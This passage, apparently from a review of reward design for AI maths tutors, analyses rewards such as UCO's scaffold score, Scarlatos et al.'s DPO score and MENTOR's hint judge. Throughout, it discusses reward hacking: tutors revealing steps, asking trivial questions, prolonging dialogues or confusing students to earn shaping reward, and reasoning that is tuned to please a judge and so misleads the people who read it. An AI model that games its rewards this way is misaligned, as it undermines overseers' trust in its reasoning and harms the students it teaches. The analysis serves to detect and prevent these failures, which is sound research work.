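With the ordinary instructions, rewarding the reasoning made the responses slightly more helpful and changed little else. With Polya's steps, it lowered disclosure by 4.2 points and raised the gain by 1.9. The paper gives one result per version and no error margins, so differences of this size may be noise. The 134% improvement in the gain that the paper attributes to "enabling thinking" comes from comparing these tutors with a different base model, for which the results list no reward, so it mixes the effects of the model, the reasoning and the training.

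None of the columns measures diagnosis. The researchers had GPT-5-mini sort more than 150,000 of the tutors' sentences into 82 categories. Some of these concern the analysis of errors, but none of those is among the ten most frequent. The reward did not make the reasoning longer, as it stayed at about 155 words per message with the ordinary instructions and 185 with Polya's. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on an outside test of teachers' decisions, compared with 16% for the base model, so the reward for reasoning did not produce that improvement.

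A more general objection to scoring private reasoning is that it can make the reasoning misleading. People read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, which works only if the reasoning reflects what led to the action. Once a judge scores the text, training favours whatever text the judge rates highly. A tutor could learn to write "he may think that a term keeps its sign when it moves, so I should find out" before every message and then tell the student to add 3 to both sides. Its reasoning would get a high rating, but a teacher who read it would get the wrong idea of how the tutor works. The bonus for the word "misconception" shows how quickly a reward can change wording. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it keeps the chain of thought, the usual name for such reasoning, from the graders that score its models.

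One can reply that a tutor writes its reasoning before its message, so better reasoning should lead to better messages, and that what counts is the effect on the student. Lee, Bae and colleagues similarly argue that a tutor's teaching intentions have to become part of its deliberation, and that limiting its visible output is not enough. The lower disclosure with Polya's steps fits this view. But the researchers did not alter the reasoning to see whether the message changed with it, so their results don't show how much the tutor's messages depend on its written reasoning. The improvements are also small, given that the method may deprive teachers of a reliable way to inspect the tutor.

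A compromise is to have the tutor fill in a separate field with its probabilities for each cause before it writes to the student. A developer can grade that field with a Brier score, without having a judge read the reasoning. Training still affects the reasoning, because GRPO reinforces all the text in a successful dialogue, but the tutor has no incentive to write reasoning that pleases a judge. The tutor might still fill in the field correctly and then ignore it, as the tutors in *MisconceptDialogue* may have ignored the diagnosis they received. A developer can test for this by changing the entry from "false rule" to "slip" and checking whether the tutor's next message changes.

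## Rewarding hints that give the right amount of help

Once the tutor has a likely explanation for why the student wrote 3x = 6, it has to choose how much to tell him. A suitable hint is correct, addresses his error, lets him take the next step, and leaves him real work. "You divided wrongly" is false, because he divided 6 by 3 correctly. "Check how you combined the x terms" directs him to a line he got right. "Remember what an equation means" will probably not get him to 3x = 12. "Write 3x = 12" gives him that line and leaves him only the division.

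Someone who knows the cause of the error can fairly easily check that a hint is true and relevant. Rewarding the other two qualities together is harder, because a more direct hint usually makes the student more likely to get the next step but leaves them less work to do.

### Graded hints and the students who skip them

Older tutoring programs stored several hints for each step, from vague to explicit. In Andes, a physics tutor, a student might have to draw the acceleration of a lift that is slowing down as it descends. The first hint is only that the lift is slowing down. Later hints explain that when an object slows down, its acceleration points against its direction of motion, and apply this rule to the lift. The last hint is to draw the arrow pointing up. Designers call a hint like this, which states the step itself, a bottom-out hint.

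Students usually asked for each hint by pressing a button, so they controlled how much help they got. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes students who press the button too fast to read the hints until they reach the bottom-out hint, then study that one for a while and enter the answer it gives. Roll, Aleven and McLaren, in *The Help Tutor*, cite a study in which such rapid, consecutive requests made up 30% of students' actions. They suggest that some students assume they have achieved the goal once the answer is correct. These students behave as if they were rewarded only for correct answers.

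A student can get a conversational tutor to state the next step, even without a hint button, by repeatedly typing "I don't know". If the reward depends on whether the student's next line is right, training will make the tutor state the step sooner.

Some designers deducted points for each hint or delayed the last one because they assumed that a student who skips to the last hint learns little. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) questioned this assumption in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*. A student who skips the vague hints may be looking for a worked example, and may learn from it by explaining to himself why the step is right.

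They tested this idea on logs from a geometry tutor. They estimated how long each student typically thought about a bottom-out hint, before and after entering the answer, and compared this time with the student's improvement from pre-test to post-test. Among 18 students using the ordinary tutor, thinking time had a correlation of 0.48 with improvement, compared with only 0.23 for total time spent on the tutor. Among 19 students who also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, the correlation for thinking time was 0.41.

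The groups were small, and conscientious students may both think longer and learn more. Prior knowledge is a less likely explanation, since thinking time was almost unrelated to pre-test scores. If the hints themselves did help, the same bottom-out hint can help one student a lot and another not at all, depending on what each does after reading it. A reward that scores only the tutor's message gives the hint the same score in both cases.

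### Multiplying success by the work left

A simple formula can reward a hint for both helping the student and leaving him work:

$$h = p \times w$$

*p* is the chance that the student's next step after the hint is correct, and *w* is the share of the work that the hint leaves for the student, from 0 to 1. The table uses invented values to apply the formula to four hints for the student who wrote 3x = 6. The weaker student knows less about equations.

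| Hint | Work left | Chance for this student | Reward | Chance for a weaker student | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Look again at your last line." | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "How can you undo the −3?" | 0.8 | 0.6 | **0.48** | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| "Add 3 to both sides." | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.8 | **0.24** |
| "Write 3x = 12." | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

For this student, the question about the −3 gets the highest reward. The weaker student seldom makes progress with it, so telling him which operation to use gets a higher reward, even though it leaves him much less to work out.

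Adding the two quantities would make the choice less clear. Their average for the weaker student's hints is 0.525, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.50, so a hint that fails 19 times out of 20 gets nearly the same reward as the best one. Multiplying them gives a low reward to any hint that does badly on either quantity.

The formula also gives the tutor a reason to diagnose the error. Suppose another student wrote 3x = 6 through a slip, and would correct it 90% of the time if told to look again and 95% if asked about the −3. Those hints would earn 0.90 and 0.76. If the tutor thinks this student and the weaker one are equally likely to have written the line, its best single hint is "Look again", which earns 0.475 on average. If it knew which student it had, it could earn an average of (0.90 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.57.

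*w* is hard to measure. Counting the steps left in the solution gives the calculation 9 + 3 as much weight as the decision to add. Suppose a judge model rates "What is 9 + 3?" as leaving half the work, because the student has to calculate. The student will almost certainly answer 12, so the question earns about 0.5, more than the question about the −3. The tutor would then learn to lead students through fragments of the solution, as the tutors in earlier experiments did.

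The formula also leaves out whether the hint is true, whether it corrects the misconception or just gets the student past this line, and whether the student is frustrated. A right next step doesn't show that he will solve another equation tomorrow. A developer would need to check each of these separately, even if *p* and *w* were exact.

### Training a tutor on the student's next reply

Scarlatos and colleagues trained a tutor on a similar trade-off, but they added the two parts instead of multiplying them. Their score *s* is the average of *y*, the predicted chance of a correct reply, and *r*, a rating of the teaching.

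Their dialogues come from MathDial, in which each conversation starts from a wrong solution to a word problem. Crowd workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students. At each turn, the researchers collected four possible tutor messages. The crowd worker wrote one, and GPT-4o wrote another with the scoring criteria in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the other two from a generic instruction to act as a maths tutor. The researchers wanted some poor messages because a model learns preferences better from varied examples.

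A model called LLMKT supplies *y*, using the dialogue and the skills the tutor's question requires to predict whether the student will answer correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect reply from the test dialogues, it predicts a higher chance of success for the correct one about 76% of the time. But GPT-3.5 played the students in those dialogues, so this figure measures how well LLMKT predicts GPT-3.5's answers rather than children's.

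For *r*, GPT-4o judges, yes or no, whether each message is accurate, moves the student forward, identifies the error, gives a strategic hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. It then gives the message an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score enters the formula. A message can therefore fail to identify the error and still get a high *r* if GPT-4o rates the rest of it highly.

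The researchers formed a pair whenever two messages for the same turn differed by more than 0.1 in *s*. This gave 9,662 training pairs. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 3,080 messages by GPT-4o, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on fixed pairs and requires no new conversations. For a preferred message *t*⁺ and a rejected one *t*⁻, written in the same context *x*, DPO minimises

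$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(t^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(t^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a message, and π_ref is the probability that the model from the imitation stage gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred message becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A small β lets the tutor move further from its starting point, and the researchers needed a low value, 0.1, to raise the predicted chance of correct replies. Once a pair exists, the loss ignores the size of the gap in *s*, so a narrow preference counts as much as a clear one.

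They tested the result on 3,101 tutor turns from 588 other dialogues:

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Identifies the error | Gives a strategic hint | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors (crowd workers) | 0.45 | 58% | 49% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 92% | 96% | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.43 | 70% | 64% | 7.20 |
| Llama, imitating the human tutors | 0.47 | 23% | 21% | 4.73 |
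| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 90% | 91% | 8.93 |
| Llama, after preference training | 0.65 | 92% | 96% | 9.37 |

Most of the rise in the rating came from imitating GPT-4o, and nearly all of the rise in predicted correct replies came from preference training. The crowd workers scored poorly partly because many of their messages just asked the student to try again.

The researchers also varied λ, the weight on predicted correctness, from 0 to 1 on a smaller set of 500 turns. As λ increased, predicted correctness generally rose and the rating fell. But raising λ from 0.75 to 1 did not improve predicted correctness further, and dropping the correctness term lowered the rating, so including a little of each signal seems to help the other. The researchers recommend values between about 0.5 and 0.75 for a tutor meant to do well on both.

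### What the score prefers

One example shows the kind of help this reward favours. A student has to find Chloe's profit on 50 dozen strawberries, which she buys at $50 a dozen and sells at $30 for half a dozen. He says that she makes $60 profit on each dozen, so he has forgotten to subtract what she paid. The human tutor reminds him that the strawberries cost her something and tells him to try again. GPT-4o works out a cost of $25 and a profit of $5 for half a dozen, then asks for the total. The trained tutor suggests finding the cost of half a dozen and asks, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?"

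LLMKT gives these messages chances of 0.33, 0.59 and 0.84. GPT-4o rates the human message 4 and the other two 10. The trained tutor therefore scores highest by a wide margin, although it has chosen the next quantity and the operation and left the student a single division. He didn't need that division, since 60 − 50 gives the profit per dozen directly. The human hint names what he forgot and lets him decide what to do about it. If it leaves 90% of the work, it scores 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.30 under the multiplied formula, and the trained tutor's question would have to leave more than 35% of the work to score higher.

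Scarlatos and colleagues think the tutor's main strength is that it poses concrete, manageable tasks. They report that these are sometimes simple arithmetic but usually more demanding, such as working out how long it takes to download 200 GB at 2 GB per minute. They also found that the tutor, like GPT-4o, sometimes ignored the progress in a partly correct answer and returned to an irrelevant error.

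Two university students judged 50 turns without knowing who had written the messages. On average, they ranked the trained tutor highest for how likely its messages were to get a correct reply, and rated its teaching 8.55, against 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors. But the two judges barely agreed. Their agreement on the rankings was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and their teaching ratings had a correlation of 0.15. Their averages are therefore weak support for the tutor, and the experiment included no real learners.

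### Looking only one reply ahead

A score based on the next reply undervalues a vague hint that the tutor can follow with a clearer one. Suppose the tutor may send the student who wrote 3x = 6 a second, more direct hint if its opening one fails, and that this failure does not change the second hint's chance of success. With the invented values above, the best plans that begin with each hint earn

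$$\text{“Look again”, then the question: } 0.30 + 0.7 \times 0.48 = 0.636$$

$$\text{the question, then “Add 3”: } 0.48 + 0.4 \times 0.27 = 0.588$$

A tutor that looks one reply ahead would open with the question about the −3, since 0.48 is higher than 0.30, but one that looks two replies ahead would begin with "Look again". The same happens with the weaker student. Opening with "Add 3 to both sides" earns 0.24, while asking the question and then telling him to add 3 earns 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.352. A one-reply reward therefore makes the tutor too direct with both students. The older tutors began with vague hints because they could always give another hint afterward.

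The calculation includes no penalty for a failed hint, which is right for simulated students but not for children, who can lose patience. A penalty of 0.16 or more for each failed opening hint would remove the advantage of starting with "Look again", because that hint fails 70% of the time and the question fails only 40%.

Scarlatos and colleagues leave longer-term outcomes, such as a test after the dialogue, for later work. Their short horizon lets them score every message separately, so the training doesn't have to work out which of eight messages helped. Adak and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which frequent rewards are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit, while delayed outcomes measure learning more directly but are noisier and depend more on the simulated student.

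### Checking a hint against the diagnosed failure

A developer can also judge a hint by whether it fits the diagnosis. *MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models being trained to solve mathematics and coding problems, rather than for people or simulated students. When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, GRPO has no successful attempt to compare with the failures, so MENTOR writes a hint, adds it to the problem and has the model try again.

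A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the failed attempts and the correct answer, and names the likely misunderstanding in a few keywords. It then writes a hint based on that diagnosis, rates the hint's quality as high or low, and rewrites any hint it rates low. If the hint keeps failing, the software uses a safe, prepared one instead.

To pass, a hint must be specific, match the diagnosed failure, and point to the concept or method that went wrong. The judge must reject a hint that is misleading or generic, or that reveals an answer, a formula or detailed steps. These criteria cover most of what makes a hint suitable, but they score the amount of help only as pass or fail.

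In one problem, the model had to use the height and sloping side of a symmetrical trapezium with parallel sides *r* and *s* to find *r*² + *s*². It repeatedly used *s* − *r* as the base of a right-angled triangle, but the base is half of that. The judge rejected the original hint because it gave away the correct base, (*s* − *r*)/2. The revised hint asked the model to draw the heights and work out the base itself. All four new attempts reached the right answer, 504.

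In another problem, the judge's demand for detail led to a hint that revealed more of the solution. The model had to count the pairs of whole numbers on two lines, and it counted (0, 0) twice because both lines pass through it. The original hint was to consider whether any pair was counted in both cases. The judge called this too vague, so the revised hint named the origin as the point to check. All four attempts then succeeded, but the revised hint had identified the duplicate, so the model had little left to do except subtract 1. Nobody tested whether the original hint would have been enough.

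Yue and colleagues compared MENTOR with eight other training methods. Of these, the one with the best mathematics average for all four models was Scaf-GRPO, which takes its hints from a prepared library. The figures are average percentages of problems solved:

| Model in training | Before training | GRPO without hints | Prepared hints | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 38.6 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 52.2 |
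| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.7 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.4 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 78.3% is the Llama model's relative improvement over its performance before any training. That model gained 5.8 percentage points over GRPO without hints, and all four models gained 4 to 5 points over training with prepared hints.

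The researchers also removed parts of the system while training Qwen3-4B. Without the separate diagnosis, the model's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2, even though the hint writer could still read the failed attempts. When the model received the diagnostic keywords themselves as the hint, it scored 83.0. Without the judging and rewriting, it scored 85.4. These are single results without error margins, but they suggest the diagnosis contributes more than the quality check.

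This contrasts with *MisconceptDialogue*, where giving the tutor the right diagnosis made no measurable difference. The difference in learners may explain the contrast, because GPT-5-mini was only simulating a misconception there, whereas MENTOR's learners could not solve the problems. MENTOR's diagnosis also draws on the correct answer and several failed attempts, while a tutor often has only one line of a student's work.

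MENTOR does not train the model that writes the hints, so these experiments don't show what would happen if a tutor were trained to satisfy the judge. They also don't show that the hints suit people. The model being trained tries a problem four times, and a parameter update then makes the successful reasoning more likely. A student may get bored with repeated attempts, and has to understand and remember a hint to learn from it.

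### When the tutor should tell

Students cannot work out some things even with a good hint. Suppose a student has found x = 4 and wants to check it in 3x − 3 = 9, but reads 3x as a two-digit number and writes 34 − 3. He cannot work out from the equation that 3x means 3 times x, because that is an arbitrary convention. The tutor should tell him what 3x means and let him redo the check.

The work-left formula rewards the wrong hint in this case. If the judge decides that telling the student what 3x means leaves no work, that hint earns 0. Asking "What do you think 3x means?" might succeed 5% of the time and leave 80% of the work, which earns 0.04, so the tutor would learn to keep asking. The formula works better if *w* counts only work the student can do. Telling him the convention then leaves him the whole check, so *w* is 1, and with a 90% chance of success the hint earns 0.9.

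A blanket penalty for disclosure has the same fault, because it penalizes the tutor equally for explaining what 3x means and for stating that x = 4. Suppose explaining the notation raises the solve rate from 0.2 to 0.9, but the judge counts the explanation as disclosure. With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor gets a reward of 0.15 for the explanation and 0.2 for the useless question. Whether this happens depends on the judge's instructions. The judge in TutorRL allows gradual clarification, and the one in EDUARDO allows the tutor to name a method once the student has made an attempt. MENTOR's judge must reject any hint that reveals a formula, so a learner that lacks the formula cannot get it from an accepted hint.

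A developer could list the definitions and conventions that the tutor may state for each problem, and tell the judge not to penalise those. The list should be written before training starts, because if the judge decides case by case, the tutor may get a higher reward by presenting a solution step as a convention, as in "by convention, we add 3 to both sides here".

Telling the student a step can also be right when he could in principle derive it but lacks the knowledge to use a hint. Shih and colleagues cite considerable evidence that students learn best from a mixture of worked examples and problems they solve with support. The tutor could solve a similar equation in full, ask the student why each step is allowed, and then return to the original equation. The reward can be based partly on how much he learnt from the example, measured by testing him on a new problem, but it should be a problem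 he can't solve just by memorising a step. On 6x − 5 − 2x = 15, a student who has only memorised "add the number to both sides" will get the right answer. On 2x + 7 = 15 he will write 2x = 22, while a student who understood the example will subtract 7.

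## Rewarding adaptation from turn to turn

Adaptation means changing strategy in response to new evidence about the student. A hint that suits a student now may be useless one message later. Suppose the tutor asks the student who wrote 3x = 6 how he could undo the −3. If he replies "subtract 3", he probably believes the false rule, and rephrasing the question won't help him. If he replies "add 3, so it's 12", he needs no more hints.

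A test score alone may be too little evidence for a tutor to decide whether to step in. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes two learners who both score 3 out of 10 in the same algebra session. Leo slows down, fails one problem five times and does not revise his work after opening a hint, so the tutor should step in. Tom is working above his usual level, corrects himself and has risen from 0 to 3 on the same items, so the tutor should keep the difficulty as it is.

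A tutor can also vary its teaching without adapting it, for example by rotating through a hint, an example and a question regardless of what the student writes. To tell variety from adaptation, a developer can change the student's last reply and see whether the tutor's next message changes too. Adak and colleagues similarly ask for evidence that a different estimate of the student's state leads to a different intervention. Of the 88 studies they coded, 20 explicitly estimated the student's state and 14 used the estimate to choose the tutor's next action. Only 9 combined both steps with an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome.

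### One score or many

TutorRL and EDUARDO score each dialogue only at the end, so training needs many dialogues to separate the effect of one message from the rest. If eight messages affected the score equally and independently, each would account for only an eighth of its variation.

Scoring every message gives a more direct signal, but the developer needs something to measure after each one, and a tutor can influence such a measure more easily than a final test. The developer can have a judge rate adaptation, as *PEARL* does with its adaptivity score, or calculate a score from the student model's probabilities.

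### UCO's progress reward

In *UCO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the second route. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the tutor with GRPO, on 2,000 problems with four dialogues each. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct simulated the student. For each point in the dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five correct replies that the student could give.

The software then calculates how probable each of these replies is for the student model. For a candidate reply *c* made of tokens *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the potential capability score is

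$$f_{\text{pot}} = \tanh\left(\alpha \max_{c} \sum_{j} \log \pi_S(c_j \mid \text{dialogue}, c_1, \ldots, c_{j-1})\right)$$

Here π_S is the student model's probability for the next token, and the formula uses the candidate with the highest probability. The researchers set α to 2. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, but the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the score lies between −1 and 0.

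A semantic quality score compares what the student actually wrote, *o*, with the candidates. The software uses an embedding model to measure how close two texts are in meaning, takes the highest similarity and subtracts 0.7. The progress reward is the average of the two scores:

$$f_{\text{sem}} = \max_{c}\, \operatorname{sim}(o, c) - 0.7 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{progress}} = 0.5\, f_{\text{pot}} + 0.5\, f_{\text{sem}}$$

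As printed, the formula for *f*_pot adds the logarithms over a whole reply, so long replies nearly always score close to −1. If tutoring raises the student's probability for each token of a correct ten-token explanation from 0.5 to 0.8, a large improvement, the score rises only from −1.0000 to −0.9997. The one-token reply "12", with a probability of 0.95, scores −0.10. The formula therefore rewards asking "What is 9 + 3?" more than asking any question that needs an explanation. Averaging the logarithms over the tokens would largely remove the effect of length, and the same improvement would then raise the score from −0.88 to −0.42. But the tutor could still score higher by asking easier questions.

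### UCO's scaffold reward

The other half of the reward concerns the amount of help. Wei and colleagues define five levels, from open questions that prompt the student to think about his own work (level 0) to the full solution of a similar problem (level 4). At each turn, Gemini writes one hint per level, and the software calculates the log-probability *P* of a correct student reply after each hint. It finds the level with the highest value and sets the target one level lower, to leave the student some effort. This is the method's estimate of the zone of proximal development. The reward is

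$$r_{\text{scaffold}} = \begin{cases} \sigma(P) + 0.5 & \text{if the tutor's message is at the target level} \\ -0.2 \times \text{(levels away from the target)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With invented log-probabilities for the student who wrote 3x = 6:

| Level | Example | *P* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, metacognitive | "How could you check your last line?" | −3.0 | −0.40 |
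| 1, strategic | "Try to get the x term alone." | −2.5 | −0.20 |
| 2, conceptual | "Which operation undoes a subtraction?" | −1.5 | **+0.68** |
| 3, step by step | "Add 3 to both sides." | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 4, demonstration | A full solution of 2x − 5 = 7 | −0.6 | −0.40 |

The step-by-step hint works best, so the target is the conceptual one. After the student's next reply, the software recalculates all five values, and the target may move. When it moves, a tutor that always uses the same level loses reward, so this formula does reward adaptation.

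The reward can still target the wrong amount of help, because it starts from the most effective hint and not from the least help that would be enough. Suppose another student wrote 3x = 6 because of a slip and would succeed 90% of the time after the open question and 95% after the step-by-step hint. The step-by-step hint is again the best, so the target is the same conceptual hint as for the first student, and the tutor loses 0.4 for asking the open question this student needs.

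The scaffold reward is also much larger than the progress reward. A message at the target level earns between 0.5 and 1, while the progress reward is at most 0.15. The dialogue's total reward is the sum of these amounts, discounted by 5% per turn, so a tutor that stays on target can earn more by prolonging the conversation. At a net 0.5 per message, five messages earn a total of 2.3 and ten earn 4.0. Comparing dialogue lengths before and after training would show whether the tutor learnt to do this.

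### What UCO achieved

Wei and colleagues tested the tutor on the same 500 problems as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, with the same Llama student and judge. They had trained UCO with a different student, which makes its result more convincing. The TutorRL rows show two of the penalties that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried.

| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (points) | Dialogues that disclose the solution | Teaching score |
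|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| UCO | 30.2 | 12.9% | 4.6 |
| UCO without the progress reward | 28.6 | 15.6% | 4.1 |
| UCO without the scaffold reward | 23.5 | 20.2% | 2.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| TutorRL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |

The paper reports that UCO reduced disclosure by 14.6 percentage points compared with the λ = 1.25 tutor, but the rate fell from 15.1% to 12.9%, which is 2.2 points, or 14.6% of the baseline rate. Chance could produce a difference of this size on 500 problems, and the λ = 0.75 tutor disclosed less than UCO. UCO's lead in solve rate also depends on its parameter settings. Wei and colleagues tried 16 others, and in 14 of them the gain fell below TutorRL's 29.1 points. The better teaching score is more convincing. On MathTutorBench, UCO also located mistakes better than the untrained model (0.45 against 0.39), whereas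 TutorRL had become slightly worse at it.

Removing the scaffold reward did far more damage than removing the progress reward. This fits the formulas, since the progress reward is small and barely changes for long replies. The researchers also varied the weight on *f*_pot and say that too much weight leads the tutor to give away information to raise the student's confidence. That could explain why disclosure rose to 14.9% at a weight of 0.9, but not why it rose further, to 16.8%, at a weight of 0.1.

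Three experienced teachers preferred UCO's dialogues to GPT-4o's in 69% of comparisons, against 61% for the TutorRL tutor. The two UCO dialogues that the paper gives as examples of adaptation show good questioning, but the simulated student makes no mistake in either, so they can't show whether the tutor changes its strategy when a student goes wrong.

UCO scores every turn but doesn't credit each message separately. The software adds the scores into one total and computes a single advantage from it, which applies to all the tutor's messages. Giving the same total as a reward at the end of the dialogue would produce exactly the same update. When Wei and colleagues put TutorRL's reward into their own training pipeline, it did worse than UCO's on all measures, which they attribute to UCO's frequent feedback. But UCO's better results must come from what the scores measure or from their finer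 gradations, because the training never used the scores' timing to decide which message deserved credit.

### Why a fall has to count

Wei and colleagues define progress as the drop in a student's uncertainty after a message. There are several ways to turn such changes into a reward. Suppose a student's mastery, as measured by a test, is 0.2 before the dialogue and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first, second and third tutor messages.

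| Tutor message | Estimated mastery | Signed change | Rises only | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 → 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 → 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | **0.4** | **0.6** | **1.4** |

A tutor that takes the student straight from 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.4, whether or not falls count. If only rises count, a tutor that confuses him along the way, so that he drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and then corrects the confusion earns 0.6. It can earn another 0.2 each time it repeats the drop and recovery. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a well-known case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learnt to ride in circles.

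Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and worked out a form that avoids them. They assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pay for the step from *s* to the next state *s*′

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount for later rewards. If Φ is the estimated mastery and there is no discount (γ = 1), this is the signed change, and the intermediate values cancel:

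$$(0.5 - 0.2) + (0.3 - 0.5) + (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$$

They proved that adding such a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and that no other form of reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of this result by noting that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive reward, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

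Tutoring adds a complication because dialogues end. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for an episode of *T* steps as the original reward plus γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀). In an endless task with a discount, the term for the final state shrinks to zero, but in the example it is 0.6, and the tutor can influence it. The signed changes therefore reward a high final estimate as well as guiding learning, and if the estimate is flawed, the tutor learns to exploit the flaw. To avoid this, a developer can set the potential to zero once the dialogue is over. This adds a last change of −0.6, so the changes add up to −0.2 for every dialogue that starts at 0.2.

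But if every dialogue in a GRPO group receives the same extra −0.2, the advantages don't change and the shaping has no effect. It helps only if the software credits messages separately. The simplest way is to give each message its own signed change, which here gives the second message −0.2. This could be unfair if the estimate fell because the tutor's question, "How did you get 6?", revealed the false rule and so enabled the next message to correct it. Crediting each message with its own change plus all later changes gives the question −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1.

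Despite its definition of progress, UCO scores the student's level after each message, as in the last column of the table, rather than signed changes or rises in that level. The tutor therefore gains nothing by confusing the student, since confusion lowers a score and recovery earns nothing extra. However, the level is estimated from candidate replies to the tutor's current question, so an easy question raises the score of a student who has learnt nothing. Subtracting the previous level wouldn't solve this, because the tutor could end with an easy question. The estimate has to come from questions that the tutor does not choose.

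### Comparing strategies at the same point

Trying several messages at the same point in a conversation is a more direct way to find out which one helped. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) does this with six strategies: a minimal hint, a step broken into smaller actions, an explicit explanation, a worked example on a similar problem, a request that the student explain his reasoning, and a contrast between that reasoning and a correct alternative.

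At each turn, the untrained tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, writes one message for each strategy. A student model reads the message and attempts the original problem ten times, and the strategy's score is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The software keeps the turn as a training example only if one strategy scores higher than all the others. It continues the dialogue with the best strategy half of the time and with a different one otherwise, so that the dialogues also include students who are still stuck after a weaker message. The researchers then train the tutor to imitate the winning strategies and messages. This is supervised training, but the same comparison could supply a reward for each message in reinforcement learning, which would take 60 student attempts per turn.

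Qwen2.5-32B plays the student. For each skill the problem needs, a record shows whether the student has mastered it, has not mastered it, or holds a particular false belief in its place, such as "twice means two more". After each tutor message, one call to the model updates the record, and another writes a reply meant to fit it. The tutor never sees the record and has to infer the student's state from the replies.

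Ambati and colleagues tested the tutor on 3,000 student-problem pairs from each of three datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and ScienceQA contains multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share solved within five tutor messages.

| Tutor | GSM8K | SVAMP | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 4.3% | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| Untrained, asked to choose a strategy | 18.1% | 34.8% | 50.7% |
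| Best single strategy | 66.4% | 79.9% | 54.0% |
| TutorRL | 62.3% | 74.3% | 60.6% |
| AdaTutor | 72.7% | 82.5% | 64.1% |

AdaTutor beat the best alternative in each collection by more than chance would explain. The comparison with TutorRL is less fair because TutorRL, unlike AdaTutor, did not receive the reference solution. The most effective single strategy was the worked example in arithmetic and the contrast in science, whether students had gaps, false beliefs or both. Assigning strategies by student type would therefore have gained nothing. Any advantage from choosing among strategies had to come from differences within a type or from changes during the dialogue.

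Between 54% and 62% of AdaTutor's messages used a different strategy from the one before. To find out whether these changes responded to the student, the researchers trained further versions that saw less of the conversation. On GSM8K, a tutor that saw no dialogue solved 50.6% of problems, while one that saw only the student's latest reply solved 72.4%, about the same as with the full history. This is good evidence that the tutor adapted, though only to the latest reply. On ScienceQA, the tutor without any dialogue did better than the one with the full history, at 66.7% against 63.9%. AdaTutor switched strategy most often there, in 85% of the longer conversations, but the switching had no measurable benefit. One reason may be that ScienceQA is multiple-choice, so students can find an answer by elimination. Minimal hints alone brought ScienceQA students to 41.7%, but GSM8K students only to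 8.4%.

Enforcing variety in the training data made the tutor worse. When Ambati and colleagues sampled the training examples so that all six strategies appeared equally often, accuracy in a GSM8K validation test fell from 90.2% to 79.8%. When they also balanced the strategies across turns, accuracy fell to 75.4%. A bonus for using many strategies could have the same effect in reinforcement learning.

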